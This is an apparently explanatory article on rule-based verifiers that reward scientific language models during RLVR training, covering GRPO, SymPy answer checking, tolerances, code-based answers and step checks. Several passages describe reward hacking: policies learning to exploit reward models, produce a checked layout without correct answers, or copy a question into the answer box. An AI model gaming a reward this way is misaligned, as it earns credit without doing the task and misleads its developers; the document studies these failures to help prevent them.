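# Rule-based verifiers as ground truth for training scientific language models

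## What a rule-based verifier does in training

A rule-based verifier is a computer program that checks a language model's response to a problem without relying on a person or a second language model to judge it. It usually returns 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Its rules are fixed, so the same response always gets the same result. Depending on the problem, the program may compare the last line of a solution with a stored answer, test whether both sides of an equation have the same units, or run a piece of code and check the output.

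Developers have long used rule-based verifiers to score models on benchmarks, and more recently to train models. A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to make rewarded outputs more probable. When a verifier determines the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematical verifiers, calls RLVR the dominant method for improving mathematical reasoning after a model's general training. RLVR is less established in the sciences, largely because of the form that scientific answers take.

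### One round of RLVR

In one first-year physics problem, a stone falls from rest for 2.0 seconds without air resistance, with g = 9.8 m/s², and the task is to find its speed at the end of that time. The dataset stores the reference answer, 19.6 m/s, with the problem. The model in training, called the policy, produces eight responses, which differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each response works through the problem and puts its final answer in an agreed place, typically inside a typeset box. The verifier extracts that answer, compares it with 19.6 m/s and ignores the working. If only the first and fourth responses match, the verdicts are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

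Something has to convert those eight digits into a change of parameters. The usual choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, and the score is the response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. For the falling stone the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of a set of zeros and ones is √(mean × (1 − mean)), which gives √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Added up over the group, the advantages come to zero. (Some implementations, such as the one in *ThinkPrior* (2026), use the sample standard deviation,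 which divides by seven where the calculation above divides by eight. The advantages then become +1.62 and −0.54, and nothing of substance changes.)

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two accepted responses and lowers the probability of those in the other six, in proportion to the advantages. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so a mistaken line in an accepted solution becomes more probable too. DeepSeek's formula also limits how much a single update can gain by changing any token's probability, and penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. The cycle then repeats with the next problems.

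If all eight responses are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the verdicts, and only the penalty for drifting, if developers use one, still affects it. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when k of G responses are correct, the update points from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, and its size scales with √(k(G − k))/G. That factor is 0.433 when two of eight responses are correct, peaks at 0.5 for an even split, and is zero when all are wrong or all are right.

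Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this expression to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for a mid-sized model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. With a bare instruction, the model solved 0.08% of them, so 99.4% of its groups would be entirely wrong, and a run of 6,400 groups would have contained about 40 useful ones. When Hou added three worked examples to the prompt, success rose to 18.3%, and four groups in five carried a signal. RLVR in this form can only strengthen solutions that the policy already finds occasionally, even if the verifier is perfectly accurate.

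### Where the method came from

The older way to reward a language model was to train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. *DeepSeekMath* also used a learned reward model with GRPO. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (November 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's published training recipe for a family of open models. *Tulu 3* kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a verified response and nothing otherwise. It optimised this objective with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. About half of the 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with checkable conditions. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smaller model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger one stayed at 93.5%.

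DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous two months later. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained with only two rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning problems. They argued that over a long run a policy finds poor outputs that such a model scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing.

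Rewards based on comparison with a stored answer are easier to game than they seemed, because a fixed rule protects only what it measures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that these rewards had been "widely assumed to be difficult to game". Hou showed the problem with a deliberately poor verifier that checked a response's layout and ignored its answer. The policy learned to produce the layout 97% of the time, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another, compared with 44.4% after training with the proper verifier.

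### What "ground truth" can mean

People who work on RLVR often say that a verifier supplies ground truth. This can mean three different things: that the output matches a reference answer, satisfies a constraint, or runs successfully on a computer.

In the falling-stone example, the verifier checks whether the response's answer agrees with a reference answer. A match shows only that the two are equal under the program's rule for equality. The reference answer may itself be wrong, as some in datasets are. The verifier also doesn't check the reasoning, so a response in which two sign errors cancel earns the full reward.

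The rule for equality can be simple for numbers, but comparing formulas requires a computer algebra system, software that manipulates mathematical expressions exactly, by the rules of algebra and calculus. It keeps √2 as a symbol whose square is exactly 2, where a pocket calculator would use the decimal 1.41421356, and it can expand, factor, differentiate or solve expressions that contain unknowns. It does this by storing each formula as a tree of operations and applying rewriting rules to the tree. To compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, a verifier can subtract one from the other, use the system to simplify the difference, and accept if the result is zero. The system that appears most often in this literature is SymPy, a free Python library. DeepSeek's developers used it to parse and compare mathematical answers when they selected model solutions for further training.

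Constraint checks test whether a response obeys a law or rule that every correct answer must obey, so they don't need a stored answer. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark for scientific problem-solving under explicit conditions, checks among other things that units and dimensions are consistent and that a formula behaves properly in limiting cases. For the stone, the formula v = gt² fails because gt² is a length, not a speed. The formula v = 2gt passes because it has the right dimensions and correctly gives zero at t = 0, but it is wrong by a factor of two. A constraint check is thus much better at showing that an answer is wrong than at confirming that it is right. Even a rejection is reliable only if whoever wrote the check chose a law that applies to the case.

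The natural way to test code is to run it. To train DeepSeek-R1, the developers ran the programs that the policy wrote against test cases. A pass shows that the program gave the right outputs for those inputs, but it may still fail on others. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which an 80-fold expansion of one benchmark's tests cut measured success rates by up to 28.9%. In science, the verifier often runs a model of something physical, such as a circuit in a circuit simulator. A pass then shows that the design works in the simulator. How well that predicts laboratory results depends on how accurate the simulator is.

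### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The following counts are invented, for a verifier that has processed 1,000 responses:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 360 | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Wrong responses | 6 (false positives) | 594 | 600 |
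| Total | 366 | 634 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 360/366 or 98.4%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, here 360/400 or 90%. Precision depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as on the verifier. If only 100 of the policy's 1,000 responses were correct, and the verifier still rejected a tenth of the correct responses and accepted one in a hundred of the wrong ones, it would accept 90 correct and 9 wrong responses, and its precision would drop to 90.9%.

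Designers can usually trade one error for the other. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares several checkers on the same answers, and the more tolerant ones had higher recall but lower precision. In one case the reference was a list of four number pairs, and the response contained the right four pairs but put each in its own box. A strict program rejected it, while more tolerant programs accepted it. OpenAI's o3, used as a model judge (a language model acting as verifier), accepted it too, but also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

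What counts as a verifier error also depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive. They add that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. This matters most when the policy can learn to produce the false positive reliably.

### Why science is harder than contest mathematics

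Competition organisers choose answers that are quick to mark. Every AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Numerical answers like these are common in the standard training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes this of DeepScaleR, a widely used collection. Scientific questions seldom have such simple answers.

Many science problems have answers that are a quantity with a unit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a reference answer of 3.5 m/s, where it is unclear whether a verifier should accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. The report found model judges inconsistent on such cases. Physical constants cause similar trouble, since a response that takes g as 9.81 m/s² gives the falling stone a speed of 19.62 m/s. The report's remedy was to rewrite each question to specify the units, the precision and any constants, which is why the stone problem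 above gives a value for g.

Other questions end in a formula, which scientists can write in many ways. *CompassVerifier* (2025) names this variety of notation in the natural sciences as a reason why automatic verifiers reject correct answers. Molecules pose a similar problem because the common text notation for chemical structures allows both CCO and OCC for ethanol. Explanations, such as why a reaction slows down, have no standard form, and no simple rule can compare two of them. These problems greatly reduce the recall of rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which average recall falls from 0.86–0.93 in mathematics to 0.35–0.58 on general science questions.

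Developers can avoid most of this by choosing only questions that a simple program can mark. The longer technical report on the same DeepSeek model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 26,000 mathematics problems whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations. The set excludes proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. All 22,000 science questions are multiple-choice, with four to eight options each. Matching a letter is about as reliable as a check can be, but a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Eight such guesses will on average include two correct ones, the same split as in the falling-stone example. With that split, GRPO would give each correct guess an advantage of +1.73.

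## Checking a final answer: numbers and formulas

An answer checker has to turn a page or more of free text into one verdict, and much of that work is parsing the text. A model can write the same quantity in many ways. In a large audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common reason checkers rejected correct answers.

Many projects use Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a free library that finds the answer in the response, converts it into a SymPy expression and compares that expression with the reference answer. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and datasets.) Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, published a smaller checker with the same stages, and used its verdicts as the reward for training a model on 2,268 physics problems. In outline it works like this:

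```
check(response, reference):
    text = contents of the last box in the response
    if there is no box: return 0
    a = normalise(text)
    r = normalise(reference)
    if r is a multiple-choice letter:
        return 1 if a = r, otherwise 0
    if a and r both convert to numbers:
        return 1 if |a − r| ≤ 0.01 × |r|, otherwise 0
    if both parse as formulas and simplify(a − r) = 0:
        return 1
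    return 0
```

### From text to expression tree

Models write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{a}{b}` produces a fraction and `\boxed{...}` draws a box around a result. The boxed answer can contain braces of its own, as in `\boxed{\sqrt{\frac{T}{m}}}`, and a search that stopped at the first closing brace would return only a fragment. Yang's program therefore counts opening and closing braces to find the end of the box. It takes the last box in a response because earlier ones may hold intermediate results.

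Math-Verify can also find answers outside a box. It tries a list of search patterns, from the most specific phrasing to the loosest, gives later matches priority over earlier ones, and returns the first candidate that SymPy can parse. Hugging Face wrote it after problems with the checker for its public ranking of open models. The old checker looked for an answer between the phrases "Final answer is" and "I hope it is correct", so it missed the answers of DeepSeek's models, which usually put them in a box. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that these models' scores almost tripled when all 3,751 submissions were re-marked with the new library.

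The next stage, normalisation, removes differences of notation that have no mathematical content. It deletes spacing and font commands, replaces the various multiplication signs with one, and rewrites fractions in a plain form. Checkers that skip these steps reject correct answers over trivial differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025), a study of false negatives, gives examples in which the response differs from the reference only by a space, or by ∞ in place of +∞. Math-Verify also turns 10% into 0.1, strips the unit from 10 cm, and can repair LaTeX with missing braces. For training, Hugging Face advises developers to switch the repairs off, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX to earn its reward.

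Parsing then converts the cleaned string into an expression tree. Suppose a problem asks for the range of a projectile launched at speed v and angle θ, and the response gives 2v² sin θ cos θ / g. The parser applies a grammar for LaTeX and produces a tree with a division at the top, a product of four factors on one branch and g on the other. LaTeX records how a formula looks, which doesn't always determine what it means. The string k(x + 1) could be k times the quantity x + 1, or a function k evaluated at x + 1. Parsers for plain text can also misread a formula. SymPy's text parser reserves the capital letter I for the imaginary unit, so the formula for electrical power, I²R, becomes −R.

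Declaring the symbols in advance removes most of this guesswork. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of research problems in condensed matter theory, required the experts who wrote the problems to list every parameter, variable and function in the answer and define them in the prompt. The prompt also forbids the model to introduce new ones. The benchmark's developers added operators for which order matters to the parser, because quantum mechanics requires them. Ordinary SymPy symbols commute, meaning that AB equals BA, so AB − BA would always come out as zero.

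### Comparing numbers

The crudest comparison is a string match, which accepts a response only if its characters match the reference exactly, so it rejects 0.50 when the reference is 0.5. Some training code still falls back on string matching. The reward function that PyTorch documents for its reinforcement learning library compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and compares strings otherwise, so the same response can earn different rewards on two computers. Updates can also change verdicts, and the package page by Kydlíček (2025), *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers*, lists 17 releases of Math-Verify in its first year. A rule-based verifier gives repeatable verdicts only if its software stays the same, and Yang fixes the exact version of SymPy for this kind of reason.

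Numerical comparison needs a tolerance. The usual rule is relative: accept a response a if |a − r| ≤ τ|r|, where r is the reference and τ is, say, 0.01 for 1%. A stone that falls 20 m from rest reaches a speed of √(2gh), and the result depends on the value that the solver takes for g. With 19.80 m/s as the reference, the verdicts are:

| g (m/s²) | Speed (m/s) | Difference | τ = 0.01% | τ = 0.1% | τ = 1% | τ = 2% |
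|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 19.80 | 0 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 9.81 | 19.81 | 0.05% | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 10 | 20.00 | 1.01% | reject | reject | reject | accept |

All three answers are good physics, and a 2% tolerance would accept them all. But it would also accept an arithmetic slip like the one in Yang's paper, where the reference is 19.6 and the response gives 19.8. That difference is 1.02%, practically the same as the difference from using g = 10. No sensible tolerance can separate a legitimate convention from a slip of equal size, which is another reason to state g in the problem. The rule also isn't symmetric. With a 1% tolerance, if the stored answer is 20.00 and the response gives 19.80, the difference is exactly 1%, and the verdict depends on whether the programmer wrote "less than" or "at most".

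A relative tolerance also causes errors when the reference is a whole number or zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, because one unit is then at most 0.01% of the reference. With a tolerance of 1%, this happens from 100 upwards, so the checker accepts a count of 101 when the correct count is 100. If the reference is zero, the permitted error is also zero, so a computed value of 10⁻¹⁷ fails. Programmers usually add a small absolute tolerance and require exact equality for counts.

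*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 71 research-level physics challenges. The physicists who wrote the challenges also specified which errors are physically acceptable. This is probably the best approach available, but it takes expert time for every problem, and training sets often have far more than 71 problems.

### Comparing formulas

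For the projectile, suppose the reference is v² sin 2θ / g and the response is 2v² sin θ cos θ / g. A string match rejects the response. SymPy's basic equality test also rejects it, because the test compares the two expression trees after only light tidying. It recognises a + b and b + a as equal but doesn't apply trigonometric identities. Simplifying the difference between the two formulas works, because SymPy's `simplify` function tries many rewriting rules, including sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ. The result is zero, so the response passes.

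Some verdicts depend on facts about the symbols that the formulas don't contain. For example, √(x²) equals x only if x is zero or positive; for x = −3 it equals 3. By default SymPy treats a symbol as a complex number and leaves √(x²) as it is. It returns |x| if the programmer declares x real, and x if the programmer declares it non-negative. A response that gives a rest energy as √(m²c⁴) therefore fails against the reference mc² until someone declares m and c positive. Declaring every symbol positive, which is tempting in physics, makes the checker accept some wrong answers. The force of a spring is −kx, where x can have either sign. With x declared positive, a checker would also accept −k√(x²), which points the wrong way for half of the motion.

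Another way to compare formulas is to put numbers into both and see whether the results agree. The choice of numbers matters. The formulas x³ + 11x and 6x² + 6 both give 12 at x = 1, 30 at x = 2 and 60 at x = 3, yet they are different: at x = 4 they give 108 and 102. Their difference is (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is zero at exactly those three points. Random points make such a coincidence unlikely, and for polynomials the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a result from around 1980, limits its probability. Let D be the difference of two polynomials that are not identical, and let d be its degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. If a program draws the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, then

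Pr(D = 0 at the chosen point) ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. The difference of the two formulas above has degree 3, so with whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 the probability of a wrongful acceptance is at most 3 in a million. Two independent points reduce it to 9 in a trillion. The bound doesn't grow with the number of variables, but it does require exact arithmetic.

Physics formulas are full of roots, sines and exponentials, which the lemma does not cover. Evaluation still works well because two different formulas rarely agree at a random point, but rounding can make equivalent formulas give different values. For example, (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are identical, but at x = 10⁻⁸ standard computer arithmetic gives 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because it rounds the cosine to exactly 1. The range of the points also matters, because a checker that tries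 only positive values cannot distinguish √(x²) from x.

### What no program can decide

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a fairly modest class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class contains the rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable x, and every expression built from them using addition, subtraction, multiplication, the exponential, the sine and the absolute value. Since A = B exactly when A − B = 0, no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas in the class are equal.

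The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sines can encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can answer that question for every equation. The absolute value then turns the question into one about equality, because |f| − f is zero everywhere exactly when f is never negative. Square roots would also work, since √(x²) = |x|.

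The theorem rules out a program that is right about every expression, but this matters less in practice than it sounds because answers to physics problems seldom resemble the expressions in the proof. For polynomials, expanding both sides and comparing coefficients always shows whether they are equal. For other formulas, the usual difficulty is that `simplify` relies on heuristics. If it reduces the difference between two formulas to zero, they are equal under the declared assumptions, and a careful checker accepts the answer. If it returns something else, the formulas may still be equal, so the checker rejects the answer only when evaluating both formulas at the same point gives clearly different values. Matching values don't prove that the formulas are equal.

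Many developers give the unsettled cases to a language model instead. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a SymPy program first tests each answer against the reference, and its acceptances are final. If the program rejects an answer or the test is inconclusive, a model judge, Anthropic's Opus 5, compares the solution with the reference answer and its worked derivation.

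### Where the stages fail

Rejections deserve that suspicion. When *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 56 questions on which a physics benchmark had rejected every attempt, it put 40 of them down to the grader and only 3 to the model. The common failures, by stage, are these:

| Stage | Failure | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The program takes an intermediate result | The response boxes the time and states the speed outside the box | False negative |
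| Extraction | A stray letter counts as a choice | The word "A" in a sentence | False positive if option A is correct, otherwise false negative |
| Normalisation | The unit stays in the answer | 180 minutes for 3 hours | False negative |
| Normalisation | The unit disappears | 10 m for 10 cm | False positive |
| Parsing | Part of an equation is lost | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 becomes 0 | Usually false negative |
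| Comparison | Intervals and sets | An ordered list for an unordered set | False negative |
| Comparison | Several valid forms | 0.4667 for 7/15 | False negative |
| Comparison | Free constants | A cos ωt + B sin ωt for C cos(ωt + φ) | False negative |
| Comparison | Renamed symbols | K for k | False negative |
| Comparison | Time-out | `simplify` doesn't finish | False negative |

The example of the lost equation comes from Hugging Face's list of errors on its old leaderboard. The same error can also produce a false positive. If the parser shortens the reference answer to 0 as well, the verifier accepts any plane equation that ends in "= 0", even if it describes the wrong plane.

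Intervals are hard to check because (1, 2) can mean a point or all the numbers between 1 and 2, and because 1 < x < 2 describes the same interval in a different notation. Math-Verify accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality, but deliberately rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval. Otherwise, a policy asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying the question into the answer box. A developer who passes the reference and the answer to the library in the wrong order reverses this protection without warning. Order can also matter within an answer, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* found the library brittle when one side was a list and the other a set.

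Whether a checker should accept 0.4667 for 7/15 is partly a matter of policy. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a checker that accepts an answer only if it can formally prove the answer equivalent to the reference. It rejects 0.4667 because the two numbers are not exactly equal, although the test set counts the answer as correct. The same checker produced a clear false negative when it failed to prove that x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 and x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 describe the same curve.

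When a problem has a family of solutions, correct answers can differ by a constant. For example, sin²x and −cos²x are both correct integrals of sin 2x, but they differ by 1. If one is the reference answer, a test that requires a difference of zero rejects the other. Comparing derivatives fixes this, but it would wrongly accept any constant in a problem where the initial conditions determine it. It is simpler to write the conditions into the question so that only one answer is correct.

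Unit conversion needs context that a mathematical checker usually lacks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of hours and minutes in the table, and another of 0.5π and 90°, which are equal only if the first is an angle in radians. In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided conversion when training models on physics olympiad problems. Their prompt tells the model to leave the unit outside the box and to put each part of a multi-part answer in its own box, so the program compares only numbers. This is reliable if the question fixes the unit, but a response that computes in centimetres and labels the result metres can pass. Percentages involve a similar choice. A checker that also compares the answer with 100 times the reference, so that 50% can be written as 50, accepts some answers that are wrong by a factor of 100.

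Specifying the symbols in the prompt is safer than having a program try every way of matching the letters in the response to those in the reference. Such matching would accept correct formulas with renamed symbols, which would otherwise be false negatives, but it would also create false positives by treating v/t and t/v as the same formula.

Verifiers use time-outs because `simplify` can run for minutes on a long expression while the training system waits. The documentation for *math rubric* describes a reward function built on Math-Verify with a default limit of five seconds. If the training code treats a time-out as a rejection, long but correct formulas lose their reward, and the verdict can depend on how busy the computer is. A separate "could not check" status would let the code leave such responses out of the update.

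### Submitting the answer as a program

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, avoided most of these problems by changing the form of the answer. Each of their 57 problems asks for a function in the programming language Python, with a prescribed name and prescribed inputs. In an undergraduate example, a photon of energy E scatters off an electron at rest through an angle θ, and the task is to find the angular frequency ω of the scattered photon. The correct formula is

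ω = 1 / [ħ/E + (ħ/mc²)(1 − cos θ)]

where m is the electron's mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The model has to write a function that takes E, m, θ, c and ħ and returns ω. The grading program extracts this function and the expert's, runs both on the same inputs, and compares the outputs within a numerical tolerance. It stops any run after 30 seconds, and code that crashes counts as wrong.

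This removes the need to parse LaTeX. The prescribed inputs fix the symbol names, and any algebraically equivalent formula gives the same outputs up to rounding. The constants of nature are also inputs, so a response can't fail for using a slightly different value of c. The format also handles special functions and multi-part answers. Zhu and colleagues use it for answers that SymPy can't manipulate reliably or that have too many equivalent forms.

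The verdict now depends on the test inputs, because a wrong formula can give the right output at some of them. A response with a sign error, 1 + cos θ in place of 1 − cos θ, is right at θ = 90°, where the cosine is zero. A response that ignores the electron's recoil, ω = E/ħ, is right at θ = 0. The photon's energy matters too. For visible light of 2 electronvolts scattered through 90°, the recoil changes ω by about 4 parts in a million, so a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 would accept the formula without recoil. The test inputs have to include conditions where plausible mistakes change the output by more than the tolerance, and choosing them takes some knowledge of the physics.

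Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, used the format for training, with more than 2,500 synthetic problems. Large language models chose the test inputs, typically five per problem, and the prompts specified conventions on which textbooks differ, such as signs in the metric. The grader accepts a response if every output lies within 10⁻⁶ of the reference. Woodward and colleagues argue that this makes false positives highly improbable, since a wrong formula would have to match at every input. Because the tolerance is absolute, that argument holds when the outputs are much larger than 10⁻⁶. But the probability of scattering light off an electron, expressed as an area, is around 10⁻²⁸ square metres, so a function that always returned zero would pass. The grader can also reject correct functions when their outputs are large. Ordinary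 computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so rounding alone can make two correct functions with outputs near 10¹² differ by more than 10⁻⁶. A relative tolerance, or units that keep the outputs near one, would prevent both errors.

Code also creates new ways to fail and to cheat. A model may derive the right formula but mistranslate it into Python, which produces a false negative if the aim is to reward physics. A function can also compute the right number by brute force, for example by solving an equation numerically, when the problem asked for a derived formula. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) therefore bans numerical root-finding, numerical integration and hard-coded constants. It enforces the ban with a language model, so part of the verdict again depends on a model judge. The training system also has to run code written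 by an unpredictable policy, so it needs an isolated environment and a time limit.

Some answers don't fit the format. Chung and colleagues excluded problems whose final answer contains tensors, derivatives or integrals, because these can take many equivalent forms that a numerical test can't easily match. They also excluded answers that describe a curved space. For example, general relativity has a known solution for the space around an isolated, non-rotating mass, but its formula depends on the coordinates, which can be chosen in infinitely many ways.

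## Checking a derivation step by step

An answer checker accepts a derivation whose errors cancel, and a standard exercise in quantum mechanics shows how easily this happens. The exercise concerns a harmonic oscillator, which could be a mass on a spring or light of one frequency between two mirrors. The oscillator's energy operator, or Hamiltonian, is

H = ħω a†a

where ω is the angular frequency and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The operator a removes one quantum of energy and a† adds one. (The formula omits a constant, ħω/2, that doesn't affect the motion.) The order of the operators matters, because aa† − a†a = 1. Physicists write [A, B] for AB − BA, the commutator of A and B, so the rule becomes [a, a†] = 1. The task is to find a(t) in the Heisenberg picture, a formulation of quantum mechanics in which the operators change with time and the state of the system doesn't. The reference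 answer is a(t) = a(0)e^(−iωt).

For the lowering operator a of a harmonic oscillator, the correct derivation uses da/dt = (i/ħ)[H, a] and [H, a] = −ħωa. Suppose a response gets both signs wrong and writes da/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, a] and [H, a] = +ħωa. The two errors cancel to give the correct answer, da/dt = −iωa, so the checker accepts it. GRPO then makes both wrong lines more probable, and the policy will fail if it repeats one of them in a problem where the other doesn't cancel it.

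### One derivation, line by line

A step check tests each line separately. It splits the text into steps, turns each step into a formal claim, recomputes the result from the lines before it, and compares that result with what the response says. For a correct derivation of a(t), the work divides like this:

| Line | Claim | What a computer algebra system can do | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
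| 1 | H = ħω a†a | Nothing | That this H describes the system |
| 2 | da/dt = (i/ħ)[H, a] | Nothing | The equation of motion, including its sign |
| 3 | [a†a, a] = a†[a, a] + [a†, a]a | Expand both sides and subtract | Nothing beyond the rules of algebra |
| 4 | [H, a] = −ħωa | Put 0 for [a, a] and −1 for [a†, a] | The rule [a, a†] = 1 |
| 5 | da/dt = −iωa | Substitute line 4 into line 2 | Lines 2 and 4 |
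| 6 | a(t) = a(0)e^(−iωt) | Differentiate, compare with line 5, set t = 0 | That ω is constant |

Ordinary SymPy symbols commute, so a program that used them would reject the correct line 4 and accept a claim that the operator a never changes. SymPy's quantum mechanics module has an operator type with the rule [a, a†] = 1 built in, but the programmer has to choose it.

Algebra can't confirm the first two lines. If the problem states H, a program can compare the response with the problem. If the problem only describes light between two mirrors, the solver has to choose H and may choose wrongly. For example, if light leaks out through the mirrors, its amplitude decays, but this H has no term for the loss. Lines 3 to 6 would still pass. A program can derive line 2 by differentiating a(t) = e^(iHt/ħ) a e^(−iHt/ħ), but it then has to assume that formula.

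In the response with two sign errors, the step check catches the wrong commutator. It would not catch a response whose only mistake is the sign in line 2, because every later line would follow correctly from the wrong equation. An answer checker would reject that response's final answer, a(0)e^(+iωt), so a step check is most useful alongside an answer check.

### A language model with a computer algebra system

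Real solutions mix prose with formulas and skip steps, so no fixed program can reliably split them into claims. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave this task to a language model that can run SymPy. They used it to select the best of many candidate solutions to the harder problems in TPBench, the physics benchmark whose answers are Python functions. They did not train a model.

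For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions. A program ran their answers on five test inputs and kept one solution from each group with identical outputs. The checking model then divided each remaining solution into numbered steps, wrote a SymPy script for each calculation, ran it, and compared the output with the result stated in the solution. If a script crashed, the model rewrote it. It then gave the whole solution a 0 or a 1. The procedure repeated this check several times and averaged the scores. Ties arose in 31% of problems, and the model settled them by comparing solutions in pairs. Solutions had 8.2 steps on average, and the model checked 83% of the steps with a script.

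With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as both solver and checker, the results were:

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5, the hardest (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judge without SymPy | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Majority vote among the 50 answers | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Model with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| At least one of the 50 correct | 85.7% | 63.6% |

The gap between 54.5% and 36.4% on level 5 is two problems, six solved against four. On level 4, majority vote solved one more problem than the SymPy checker. Gao and colleagues also tested two other models. Across all models and levels, the checker selected a correct answer in 48 of 86 cases and majority vote in 42, but many of those cases are the same problem with a different solver. The evidence weakly favours step checks. Gemini's results without SymPy are perhaps more telling. It did worse than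 majority vote on both levels, even though one of its prompts asked it to look for two major errors that cancel each other out.

According to the study, the checker could verify algebra with polynomials and their ratios, standard derivatives and integrals, and residues (a tool for evaluating integrals in the complex plane). It could partly verify approximations and limits. It could not verify general calculations with tensors, which are needed in general relativity, or the advanced path integrals of quantum field theory, which sum over every possible history of a system. The checker sometimes penalised correct steps because it could not verify them. A separate verdict for steps it cannot verify, like the "unavailable" status that Qu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use in *QuantumQA*, would avoid this.

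A worked example in the paper shows that the scripts can catch a wrong step but still pass later steps that depend on it. The problem concerns the distribution of dark matter, and one solution needed the integral of X times a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, from a cut-off upwards. The solution's result was proportional to σ², but SymPy's was proportional to σ. A second integral was wrong by the same factor. The checker flagged both and rejected the solution. It passed the other six steps, including four that used the wrong integrals, because their algebra was consistent.

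One of those passes was a mistake. For the last step, the model wrote the simplified formula into the script itself, so SymPy never derived it. The solution's formula contains the function erfc where the script has erf. These are different functions (they add up to 1), but the model marked the step as correct. The mistake did no harm here, since the solution had already failed. SymPy does the calculations, but a language model decides what to calculate and whether the result matches, so this method doesn't meet the definition of a rule-based verifier.

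### Rewarding the steps before the first error

To use step checks in training, developers have to turn them into a number. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, reward a response according to how far it gets before its first error:

r = e / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of steps and e is the position of the first wrong one. A response with no errors gets a reward of 1. A six-line derivation of a(t) would get 2/7, or 0.29, if its first error were in line 2, and 4/7, or 0.57, if it were in line 4. An answer check would give both responses the same reward.

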